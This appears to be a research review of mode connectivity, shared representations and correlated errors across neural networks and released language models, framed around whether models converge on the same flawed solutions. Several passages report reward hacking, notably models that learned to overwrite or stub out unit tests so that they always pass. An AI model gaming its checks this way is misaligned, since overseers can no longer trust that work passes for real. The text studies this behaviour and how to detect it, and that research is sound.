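Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that neuron order explains the barriers between networks trained from different starting weights. Git Re-Basin, by Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues (2022), introduced practical ways to search for a matching order and removed the barrier between some wide image classifiers. In *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024), Sharma, Kwok and colleagues point out that these results support only a weak form of the conjecture, in which every pair of networks has its own matching order. For all networks to share one basin, each needs a single reordering that connects it to all the others at once. Sharma and colleagues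 found some evidence for this stronger form, because barriers among three networks shrank as they became wider.

### Transformers up to seven billion parameters

Reordering neurons is not enough for transformers. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) also uses rotations. Every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a running vector. Rotating that vector and adjusting each layer's weights to compensate leaves the output unchanged. Theus and colleagues trained these rotations and reorderings to lower the loss of the mixed models. This eliminated the barrier between small image transformers but left a barrier of 0.41 between two small GPT-2-style language models.

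Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, transform both models instead of only one and use more kinds of weight changes that leave a model's output the same. The table gives barriers before and after alignment.

| Pair of models | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Image transformers, 6 layers (Theus and colleagues) | 1.69 | 0.00 |
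| GPT-2-style, 6 layers (Theus and colleagues) | 4.35 | 0.41 |
| Pythia, 160 million parameters (Li and Shen) | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 1 billion (Li and Shen) | 4.60 | 0.23 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion (Li and Shen) | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| Hugging Face test models, 1.8 billion (Li and Shen) | 7.50 | 0.55 |
| OLMo, 7 billion (Li and Shen) | 8.10 | 1.53 |

The two Pythia models in each pair trained on nearly the same text, one with duplicates and one without. The Hugging Face models trained on two different collections, and a larger barrier remained between them, though their architecture also differs from Pythia's. Size alone does not explain the results, because OLMo's barrier is more than eight times that of a Pythia model of similar size.

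These low barriers probably overstate how well the mixed models work. Li and Shen trained the alignment on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured the barriers on held-out text from it. One tenth of the way along the largest Pythia path, the mixed model had a perplexity (e raised to the loss per token) of 9.7, compared with about 13 for both original models. Alignment doesn't change the original models, so it probably adapted the mixtures to WikiText. On other tasks, the mixtures did much worse than the originals. For the 1-billion-parameter pair, accuracy on a set of science questions was 83.9% for the original model, 35.5% for an unaligned mixture and 64.4% for an aligned one.

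### Solutions found by different optimizers

The training recipe also includes the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared AdamW, the standard choice for language models, with the newer Muon. In theory, if training converges, AdamW with weight decay limits the largest individual weight, while Muon limits the largest singular value of each weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch any input.

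They trained GPT-2-style models with about 30 million parameters on five datasets. After alignment, straight paths between models trained with the same optimizer had loss barriers of 0.18 to 0.45. Allowing one bend in the path reduced the barriers to between 0.01 and 0.06. They then used a bent path to connect an AdamW model to a Muon model, both with about 50 million parameters. The loss stayed between 3.48 and 3.55 at every point they report.

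Yet the weights changed steadily along that path. Stable rank, which measures how evenly a matrix spreads its effect over different directions, rose from 61 at the AdamW end to 140 at the Muon end. It is the sum of the matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of them. So the choice of optimizer clearly affects the weights even when a low-loss path joins the solutions. In similar tests, models partway along such a path did better on unfamiliar text than the losses of the two end models would predict. Models with equal loss on the training distribution therefore behaved differently on other text.

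Zhang and colleagues also prove that two optimizers can find solutions with no zero-loss path between them. In their example, a network with two neurons fits a small dataset perfectly in several separate regions. With suitable weight decay, the AdamW solutions lie in one region and the Muon solutions in another, and any path between them must reach a loss of at least 0.5. In wide two-layer networks, all perfect solutions form one connected set. Each optimizer's permitted solutions form a connected part of that set, and the two parts may or may not overlap.

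### Networks that rely on different cues

Low loss along a path is weak evidence of how the models at its ends solve the task. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* by adding a small box to images of animals and vehicles. The box's position revealed the correct label. Networks trained on these images learned to use the box, while networks trained on the same images without boxes learned to use the pictured object.

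Lubana and colleagues call two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their performance intact. By this definition, the box-reading and object-reading networks are different, since moving the box ruins the performance of only the box-reading networks. A simple curved path of low loss still connected the two kinds, but a straight path of low loss did not, even after the neurons were reordered.

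"Mechanistic Mode Connectivity" conjectures that if no straight low-loss path joins two networks after accounting for symmetries, the networks must be mechanistically different. The paper proves this for a simplified network with one hidden layer and supports it with experiments on larger image classifiers. It notes that the converse can fail, because a straight low-loss path can join mechanistically different networks in exceptional cases. The conjecture is also hard to apply to a measured loss barrier, because the search for an alignment may have missed one that lowers or removes the barrier.

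Their fine-tuning experiments show how a model can keep a shortcut that ordinary tests don't reveal. They trained a network on images, 60% of which contained the box, then fine-tuned it on 2,500 images without it. The table compares gentle fine-tuning with their method, connectivity-based fine-tuning.

| Test images | Accuracy after gentle fine-tuning | Accuracy after connectivity-based fine-tuning |
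|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.8% | 74.1% |
| Box in the position for the correct label | 98.7% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| Box unchanged, object replaced | 90.1% | 8.8% |

In the last row, high accuracy is bad because it means the network relies on the box and ignores the object. Gentle fine-tuning produced a network that did well without boxes but returned to the shortcut whenever a box appeared. With low learning rates, fine-tuned networks generally stayed linearly connected to the original.

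Connectivity-based fine-tuning raises the loss along the straight line back to the original network. It also makes the network's average internal representations of images with and without the box more similar. Both parts were necessary, because moving to a different region changes the mechanism but doesn't determine the new one. The method requires examples with the shortcut as well as clean ones, and it worked less well on a harder dataset. With the box in 90% of that dataset's training images, the resulting network's predictions still followed the box 46% of the time when the object was replaced.

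### From one region to one degenerate solution

These results show that solutions in one connected low-loss region need not be the same degenerate solution. In a sufficiently large network, some continuous low-loss path joins any two solutions, even ones that use completely different cues. A curved low-loss path should therefore connect two reward-hacked models whether or not they learned the same hack.

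For policies that give one answer per prompt, average reward is linear in the probabilities of the answers. If a policy that always pads its answers and a policy that always refuses both receive the highest possible proxy reward, then so does a policy that pads with probability t and refuses otherwise, for every t between 0 and 1. A straight path of maximum reward therefore joins the two in the space of policies, even though padding and refusing are different failures that may need different remedies.

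A straight low-loss path between two models' weights is stronger evidence of similarity than a curved one, but for fine-tuned models it may only reflect a shared starting point. A path also can't show whether training returns to a solution, as it did when narrowly misaligned models became generally misaligned again. A more informative test would interpolate between two models trained well past the peak of gold reward and track both gold reward and the particular hack along the path.

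### Six ways to train on the same solutions

*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing the recipes used for language models. The researchers used six methods, with the same random seed, to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct on math solutions that a stronger model had written in advance. For each method, they computed the total change in weights and its cosine similarity with the change from supervised fine-tuning.

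| Method | How it uses the solutions | Cosine with supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Imitates all of them | 1 |
| RFT | Imitates only the correct ones | 0.98 |
| RIFT | Weights each one by its reward | 0.97 |
| Offline GRPO | Compares each one with others for the same problem | about 0.74 |
| DFT | Weights each token by its current probability | 0.57 |
| DPO | Compares pairs of correct and incorrect ones | about 0.06 |

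They looked for barriers by mixing the weight changes and measuring the loss on the correct final answer placed immediately after a grade-school math problem. Between supervised fine-tuning and offline GRPO, the loss rose steadily from 2.06 to 4.93, with no hump. They conclude that these two methods and RIFT share a basin, and that a sharp barrier separates RIFT from DPO.

The evidence for the DPO barrier is weak. The reported loss on that path rises from 3.82 to 7.06 and then to 8.64, which is the loss of the DPO model itself. Much of the rise therefore comes from the DPO model scoring badly on this measure, although it was the most accurate of the six models, at 93.5% compared with 87% to 88% for the others. Nikolich and colleagues warn that the measure depends on answer length. DPO produced much longer solutions, with a median of 5,100 characters on correctly solved competition problems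 compared with 1,100, so the DPO model gives a low probability to a bare answer straight after the question, however well it reasons. They argue that the barrier remains after allowing for length. Measuring the accuracy of the mixed models would be a better check.

DPO also used a tenth of the other methods' learning rate and trained on about 1,800 pairs, while they trained on about 75,000 solutions. Its total weight change was about a thirteenth of theirs. The original model scored 94.0%, so DPO seems to have largely preserved existing ability, while the other five methods lowered it. The five are a modest example of different training losses degrading a model in a similar way, though three of them are nearly the same method and all five used the same data.

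Updates in nearly unrelated directions can lead to the same basin. The updates from two supervised runs with different seeds had a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.36, yet the loss midway between the runs rose by just 0.004. The low cosine also means that part of the close agreement between methods comes from using the same random starting values for the added weights. Online GRPO, which trains on the model's own fresh answers, had a cosine of 0.025 with supervised fine-tuning. Nikolich and colleagues take this to mean that it leaves the shared basin, but they report no interpolation for it, and a low cosine alone is not enough to show that.

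### How far a language model can move

The low-loss region around a single model also matters because it limits how much fine-tuning can change the weights before existing abilities fail. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* measured this region by adding random noise to the weights. In models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, benchmark scores stayed essentially constant up to some level of noise and then collapsed. In a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, they declined gradually.

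This flat floor appears mainly when a benchmark scores each answer as right or wrong. The landscape is smooth when measured by the probability of the correct text. Noise can therefore change a model's confidence or wording without changing its benchmark score. Two models on the same flat floor could differ in ways that don't affect their scores.

Fine-tuning moves weights in a non-random direction, and its effect on safety depends on the training. Along the line from Qwen2.5-7B to its official long-context version, safety held up about as well as under random noise. Fine-tuning on general instructions from a different source gave a narrower range over which the model stayed safe. Ten steps of training on harmful requests destroyed safety almost at once but left mathematics, coding and general knowledge intact. A model can thus leave the basin for one ability while staying inside the basins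 for others, so whether two models share a basin depends on the ability being measured.

The researchers also prove a limit on how much damage any fine-tuning can do, but it covers only tiny changes to the weights. The proof applies to a model that keeps random noise with standard deviation σ in its weights. If the noisy model is safe on 90% of prompts and fine-tuning moves the weights a total distance d, the guaranteed safe rate afterward is Φ(1.28 − d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In their example σ is 0.003, so the guarantee falls to 50% at a distance of about 0.004. By comparison, the supervised updates that Nikolich and colleagues measured in a smaller model had a length of about 3, and adding noise with σ = 0.003 to 7 billion weights moves them a total distance of about 250.

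Adding noise to the weights during pretraining widened the basin of a 127-million-parameter GPT-2 model and reduced how much it lost in later fine-tuning. A wider basin could help preserve good behavior, but it would presumably preserve bad behavior just as well.

### The universal subspace hypothesis

In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) make the bolder proposal that networks with the same architecture converge on a small set of directions in weight space. They examined more than 1,200 models, including 500 image transformers and 500 adapters for the language model Mistral-7B. For each layer, they subtracted the average weights and looked for the few directions that account for most of the remaining variation. They then rebuilt each model using only those directions.

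The rebuilt models often worked well. Five image transformers outside the collection of 500 averaged 87.8% accuracy when rebuilt with 16 directions per layer taken from that collection, compared with 91.3% before. However, all 500 Mistral adapters modify the same base model, and many of the downloaded transformers may also descend from common checkpoints. Networks trained from scratch are a better test of convergence. Kaushik and colleagues trained nine image classifiers separately on different datasets, and these averaged 77.9% accuracy after rebuilding, compared with 81.0% before. Nine networks are still few for a claim about universality.

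As a control, they rebuilt adapters from the leftover directions, and performance dropped sharply. This is a weak control because the leftover directions, by construction, account for the least variation. A stronger control would rebuild each model from directions found in unrelated models with shuffled neurons. The seed comparison by Nikolich and colleagues also fits poorly with the claim that convergence is largely independent of initialization. Across their two seeds, the main output-side direction of each adapter agreed almost perfectly, but the input-side direction was nearly unrelated.

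Kaushik and colleagues' theorem shows that if tasks have a dominant shared subspace, enough well-trained models will reveal it. They state that the theorem does not prove that a universal subspace exists. They leave experiments that isolate the effects of individual factors to future work, and they ask whether networks in a shared subspace also inherit the same biases and failures.

Models could still reach different solutions even if they all shared one subspace. The 500 Mistral adapters perform 500 different tasks, and each has its own coordinates within the shared directions. Kaushik and colleagues use these differences to store a collection of models as one set of directions plus a short list of coordinates for each model. A padding policy and a refusing policy could share every direction and differ only in their coordinates.

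### Averaging the weights of reward models

Linear connection has a practical use against reward hacking. In *WARM* (2024), Alexandre Ramé and colleagues fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained model and averaged their weights. Averaging works only if the models are linearly connected, which their shared pretraining makes likely. Without a linear connection, the average could be as useless as the midpoint in the two-neuron example. Unlike an ensemble, the averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single reward model.

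Averaging weights also suppresses one model's quirks more strongly than averaging scores does. Suppose a reward model's reliance on a feature is the product of two weights, one that detects the feature and one that passes it to the score. If only one of five models uses the feature, with both weights equal to 1, averaging the five scores reduces the reliance to 1/5, while averaging the weights reduces it to 1/5 × 1/5, or 1/25.

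On a summarization task, a policy trained against the averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained against a single reward model. The win rate alone can't show whether averaging raised peak quality or reduced the decline after it. Averaging, like ensembling, doesn't remove errors that all the models share, and Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that these could include treating length as a sign of quality.

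## Measurements of whether models share internal representations

Two networks can have very different weights and still organize their inputs in the same way, so researchers also compare the networks' activations. They give both models the same inputs, record the activations at some layer, and compute a single similarity score. One model may have more activations than the other, and the first activation in one need not correspond to the first in the other. Most scores therefore compare relations among the inputs, such as whether both models place "cat" closer to "dog" than to "truck".

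### Two similarity scores

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses every pair of inputs. For each model, subtract the average activation vector from each input's vector, then take the dot product of the results for inputs i and j. This gives a table K for one model and a table L for the other, and

CKA = Σ K_ij · L_ij / √( Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij² ),

where each sum runs over all i and j. CKA is 1 when one table is a positive multiple of the other, so rotating a model's activations or rescaling them all equally doesn't change it.

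The mutual-neighbor score uses only the closest inputs. If N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the k nearest neighbors of input i in models A and B, the score is

average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

An invented example with four items shows how the two scores can disagree.

| Pair | Distance in model A | Distance in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 1 | 10 |
| Car and truck | 1 | 10 |
| Either animal and either vehicle | 10 | 11 |

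Every item has the same nearest neighbor in both models, so the mutual-neighbor score for k = 1 is 1. But model A has two tight clusters, while the four items in model B are almost equally far apart, so CKA is only 0.71. Even 0.71 overstates the agreement, because randomly shuffling the items in one model gives an average CKA of 0.57. The same shuffling gives an average neighbor score of 0.33.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

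*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained with different objectives, data and types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, the shadows are the images and text from which the networks learn.

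"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 vision models and found that those that performed well on more tasks had representations more similar to each other's than the weaker models did. It then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models images from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more the captions it represented as similar corresponded to images that the vision models represented as similar.

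The highest score was only 0.16. The test used ten neighbors and 1,024 image–caption pairs, so this score means that between one and two of an item's ten neighbors matched on average. By chance, about 0.1 neighbors would match. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this score reflects strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement.

They also prove that representations converge in an idealized world. Suppose a model learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. Under mild conditions, the best representation f satisfies

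f(a) · f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ] + constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability of seeing a and b together. If every event has exactly one image and one caption, and each identifies the event, these probabilities are the same for images and text. The two models then have the same table of dot products. Real captions leave out much of the image, and longer captions did bring language models closer to vision models. The proof covers learning from co-occurrence and doesn't extend to training on a reward.

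### Which causes would also favor a shared bad solution

Huh and colleagues suggest that models converge because they train on many tasks, have large capacity and tend to find simple solutions. Training on many tasks narrows the choice of representation, since fewer representations work for a hundred tasks than for ten. Their argument gives little reason to expect models to share a degenerate solution, because a degenerate policy may only have to satisfy one grader, which many different policies can do. Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that perform well on many tasks, and acknowledge that shortcuts detached from reality may suit a special-purpose system better. Consistent with this limit, they found that CLIP, a family of vision models trained with captions, became less aligned with language models after fine-tuning on image classification alone.

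Greater capacity could make models converge on a bad solution as easily as a good one. Larger networks can represent more functions, so two of them are more likely to both be able to reach the same optimum. If they maximize the same flawed reward and it has a single best policy, greater capacity should bring both closer to that policy. If they maximize different rewards, greater capacity would bring them closer together only if the rewards had similar optima, as in the example where many proxies led to the same padded answer.

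Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to find simple fits to their data. Huh and colleagues expect it to be stronger in larger networks. Of these causes, it may be the most likely to produce a shared bad solution, because a shortcut is often simpler than the task. For example, Lubana and colleagues trained image classifiers that learned to use the position of a box instead of recognizing the object. But the simplest shortcut depends on the data and the grader, so changing either could lead to a different shortcut.

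### Does similarity grow once chance is removed?

According to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), larger models can look more alike by chance. When two models' activations are independent random numbers, the expected CKA grows roughly in proportion to the number of activations divided by the number of inputs. The expected neighbor score is k/(n − 1) for n inputs, regardless of the number of activations. Depth adds another bias because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, which gives deeper models more chances at a high one.

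To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairing of images and captions many times and recompute the highest score each time. They set a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and report

calibrated score = max{ (score − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 }.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the neighbor score's correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. Other global measures also lost most of their trend with capability. The researchers conclude that models are converging on which inputs are neighbors, but they found little evidence of convergence in overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

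Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the calibration itself can remove a trend. The chance level of CKA is higher for layers whose activations vary in many directions. When researchers calibrate the highest score over all layers, the threshold tends to be set by the pair of layers with the highest chance level, even if a different pair produced the highest score. Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large model scores 0.45 with a threshold of 0.35. Their calibrated scores are 0.25 and 0.15, so the large model now appears less aligned.

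The next table gives the rank correlation between CKA and language-model size in four families, averaged over vision models.

| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues chose the layer in advance, either halfway through the model or at the end, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any family. They therefore consider global convergence an open question.

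Their explanation is incomplete, because calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, contrary to their prediction. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA results come from only three model sizes each. The trends also depend on how researchers prepare the activations. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values before scaling each vector to the same length. When Shi and colleagues scaled the vectors without clipping, the middle-layer trends for BLOOMZ reversed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for the neighbor score.

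### Shared relations and different distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing neighbor scores with CKA mixes two differences, because neighbor scores are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, the paper adds a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, the measure connects all the inputs into a minimum spanning tree, the network of links with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

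This overlap also grew with model capability, and across the 204 model pairs it had a rank correlation of 0.968 with the neighbor score. You and colleagues then required distances to agree by giving each shared neighbor or link the weight

exp( −|log d_A − log d_B| / t ),

where d_A and d_B are its normalized lengths in the two models and t sets the tolerance. A 10% mismatch in length reduces the weight to 0.39 at t = 0.1 and almost to zero at t = 0.01. At those two settings, the local score kept 39% and 6% of its original value, and the global score 35% and 6%. Some decline is inevitable under a stricter test, but the growth with capability flattened too. They conclude that models converge on relations among inputs far more than on distances, at both scales.

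The evidence for the global half of this conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the tree measure mostly repeats the neighbor score for k = 1. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbor. In the four-item example, these links make up two of the tree's three. Shi and colleagues found that they account for about 88% of the links that vision and language models share. The remaining links matched more often than chance in nearly all model pairs, but did not clearly match more often in larger models.

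Neighbor agreement between vision and language models also seems to reflect shared broad categories, not finer distinctions. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) measured neighbor agreement on much larger collections, where an input's nearest neighbors are far more similar to the input. With k = 1, agreement between vision and language models fell about fiftyfold as the collection grew, while agreement between models of the same type fell at most twofold.

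Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this fall to keeping k fixed as the number of images grows. Ten neighbors are the closest 4% of 256 images but the closest 0.06% of 16,384. As the set grew from 256 to 16,384 images, the median score for vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The score expected by chance fell faster, so the median rose from about twice chance to about 14 times chance. Models that differed only in their random seed kept nearly the same score throughout, which suggests that models trained in similar ways share fine distinctions that models trained in very different ways do not.

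These studies agree that vision and language models share some neighbors well beyond chance, but that their exact distances match much less closely. In the standard tests, neighbor agreement also rises with model capability. All four studies compared pretrained models, so none tests whether strongly optimizing a reward makes representations more alike.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) proposes a statistical model that may explain how neighbors could match across trained models when distances don't. Each object has a few attributes, which are the same for every trained model, but each trained model gives them its own weights and adds noise. If cats and dogs share many attributes, they will be neighbors in any good model, but the distance between them depends on how the model weights those attributes. The noise should be smaller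 for objects that appear more often in training, and language models did agree more with text-embedding models on common words than on rare ones. Strong optimization often leads to unusual answers, so if this account is right, models may represent those answers less similarly than ordinary text.

Two runs of the same recipe can also produce different distances between inputs when the task doesn't determine those distances. If one run doubles an activation and halves the weight applied to it, the output stays the same but the distances change. Shi and colleagues trained simple linear networks to reproduce their inputs. Without regularization, none of 48 pairs of runs met their tests for matching neighbors, distances or CKA, regardless of the amount of training data. With weight decay, which penalizes large weights, runs reliably met all three tests once they had about 4,000 examples. In larger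 image networks, neighbors could match even without weight decay.

### One path through the space of predictions

Comparing predictions avoids this ambiguity, because rescaling an activation and adjusting its readout to compensate doesn't change the predictions. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers in 2,296 configurations that differed in architecture, size, optimizer, regularization, data augmentation and random seed. They saved 151,407 versions of these networks during training and treated each version's predicted probabilities for all 50,000 training images as one point in a 450,000-dimensional space.

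Three dimensions captured 76% of the structure in the distances between these points. Architecture separated the networks' paths the most, followed by the optimizer and batch size. Larger networks followed nearly the same path as smaller ones of similar design, but faster.

The researchers also started some networks far from the usual path by first training them on random labels. Once trained on the correct labels, these networks quickly joined the path the others took. One would expect an attractor to draw displaced networks back in this way, but this path leads to correct answers. All networks that fit the training labels must end with similar predictions on those images, so it is the similarity of their routes that is surprising. The architectures differed more on new images, where the training labels don't determine the answers. Language models trained on a reward are closer to the case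 of new images, since a grader usually accepts many different answers.

Two years later, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025), in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, traced the shared path mainly to the task. They analyzed linear regression. Each training step multiplies the error along a given direction in the data by 1 − αλ, where α is the step size and λ measures how much the data vary in that direction. With α = 0.5, ten steps leave 0.1% of the error where λ is 1 and 95% where λ is 0.01. In real images, text and sound, λ falls steeply from one direction to the next, so every model learns the same few directions first. Small initial weights and short training also keep the path narrow.

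Linear models trained on the same images followed a path similar to that of deep networks, which supports this explanation. The explanation also limits what the shared path implies about reward hacking, because the path depends on the target outputs as well as the inputs. Models trained on the same prompts with different rewards therefore have no particular reason to follow the same path.

### The same concept directions in models that cheat and models that don't

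Even a perfect similarity score would not show how each model uses its representations. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, draw on a problem from the philosophy of mind. If a brain state occurs both when someone sees a dog and when they mistake a horse for a dog in poor light, correlation alone can't determine whether the state represents only dogs or also badly lit horses. One influential answer is that what the state represents depends partly on what the rest of the system does with it. By this standard, the attention heads that Haseeb and Tahir found in misaligned models are better evidence of a shared mechanism than a similarity score, because moving the heads between models changed the receiving model's preferences.

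Reward hacking is a direct test of whether shared representations lead to shared behavior. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models on programming problems for 200 steps, rewarding code that compiled and passed all the tests. In one version of training, the model could also rewrite the tests, although the prompt didn't suggest it. Wu and Tang later measured how often each trained model cheated when it could rewrite the tests, and how many problems it solved when it couldn't.

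| Model | Could rewrite tests in training | Cheated when able to | Solved when unable to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Yes | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | No | 2.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 1.9% | 6.8% |

They also looked for directions in the activations that correspond to taking shortcuts, deceiving and being aware of evaluation. For each concept, they wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in that concept and averaged the difference in activations. They did this for the original model and both trained versions. For all three concepts, the trained models' directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original's, and so at least 0.96 with each other. Two models can therefore have nearly identical directions for these concepts even when one almost always cheats and the other rarely does.

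The models differed in how strongly their own answers activated the shortcut direction. This activation rose with cheating in the models that could rewrite the tests and stayed level in the others. However, the directions are only a small part of what a model represents, and Wu and Tang measured them on general sentences with no code, so other parts of the representation may have changed. The models were also trained only briefly from the same starting model, which makes similar directions likely whatever the reward.

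The two models did converge in behavior. Both first tried to rewrite the tests but kept checks that their own code failed. They then went back to solving problems honestly, received little reward, and finally learned to replace the checks with print statements that always passed. Both models followed this sequence with five random seeds each. But on easier problems, Phi-4-mini received enough reward from solving them and never returned to cheating, while Llama still did. Whether the models shared this solution therefore depended on how much reward they could get from honest work.

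Because the shortcut direction is stable, a detector built from the original model still works after training. Wu and Tang used this detector to reduce the reward for answers that strongly activated the direction, which cut cheating to 24.9% for Phi-4-mini and 15.1% for Llama. They write that they took the activations from the end of the prompt, but this must be an error, because activations there are identical for every answer to the same problem and would produce no penalty. The runs lasted only 200 steps, so they don't show whether longer training would teach a model to cheat without activating the direction.

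## Comparisons of the mistakes and answers of released models

Most of the experiments so far used small models that one research group trained for the purpose. Released models come from separate companies that developed their own full-scale training recipes, with their own data, rewards and engineering, and researchers can compare them by giving them the same questions. However, outside researchers can't control how these models were trained, and they rarely know what data a developer used, which starting model it chose or how hard it optimized any reward. Developers also choose which version to release, so a model that collapsed in training would probably never be compared.

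Agreement between released models is also weaker evidence of convergence than a shared degenerate solution would be. Two models may give the same wrong answer to an exam question because neither learned the fact, rather than because of a flawed reward.

### Wrong answers in common

Two accurate models often agree just because both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. It uses multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, one run by the model-sharing company Hugging Face and the other, Helm, run by Stanford.

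| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 0.127 | 0.333 |
| Average agreement when both models were wrong | 0.423 | 0.60 |
| Pairs that agreed more than chance | 100% | 97.5% |

Models from the same company agreed more than others, but more accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company. On Helm, their regression predicts an agreement of 0.60 for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 0.74 if both are one standard deviation more accurate. Models from different companies can still have a common origin. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, though Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between them.

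The chance baseline assumes that every wrong option is equally attractive. If three-quarters of the errors on a four-option question instead went to one tempting option and the rest split evenly between the other two, two models that err independently would agree 59% of the time when both are wrong, almost exactly the Helm average. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to correct and attract more accurate models. Their results show that errors are far from random, but the cause could lie in the questions as well as in the models.

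Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a similarity measure called CAPA that adjusts for accuracy and uses the probability a model gives to each option. For each question, they multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. The average over questions, c_obs, is how often the models would agree if each drew its answers from its own probabilities. Let p₁ and p₂ be the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and let every question have m options. Independent models would then agree at the rate

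c_exp = p₁ · p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(m − 1),

and the similarity is

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

On four-option questions, two models that are each right 60% of the time have an expected agreement of 0.41, so an observed agreement of 0.70 gives a CAPA of 0.49. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would have to agree on about 90% of questions to get the same CAPA.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend. Tempting wrong options could still explain it, because their formula for expected agreement also treats all wrong options as equally attractive.

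Shared errors limit the value of polling several models and taking the majority answer, just as they limit the value of extra judges in training. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly. A vote of all 15 got 84.3%, beating 11 of the models but not the top four, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If 15 models with the same average accuracy, about 75%, made independent errors, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

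The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of this agreement must come from the questions. Several of the hardest depended on a document missing from the prompt or on a court ruling issued after the models' training. Others had "both" or "none of the above" as the right answer, and the models tended to choose a concrete option instead.

Manrique and colleagues also found that the four most accurate models gave similar answers, and that Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's. They conclude that capability matters more than training lineage. But their comparison also counts agreement on right answers, and two models that are each 90% accurate must agree on at least 80% of questions.

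### Correlated forecasts

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports even higher agreement in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro defined a model's error as its probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after excluding questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that the three models amount to a single oracle with noise.

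That conclusion is too strong, because every model's error includes the same outcome. Suppose half the answers are yes, and two forecasters choose their probabilities independently and at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The outcome adds a variance of 0.25 to both errors, and each forecast adds 0.04 to its own error, so the errors have a correlation of 0.25/0.29, or 0.86, even though the forecasts are unrelated. The human figure can't serve as the missing baseline because it comes from earlier research, not from these questions. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a simpler sign of a shared mistake.

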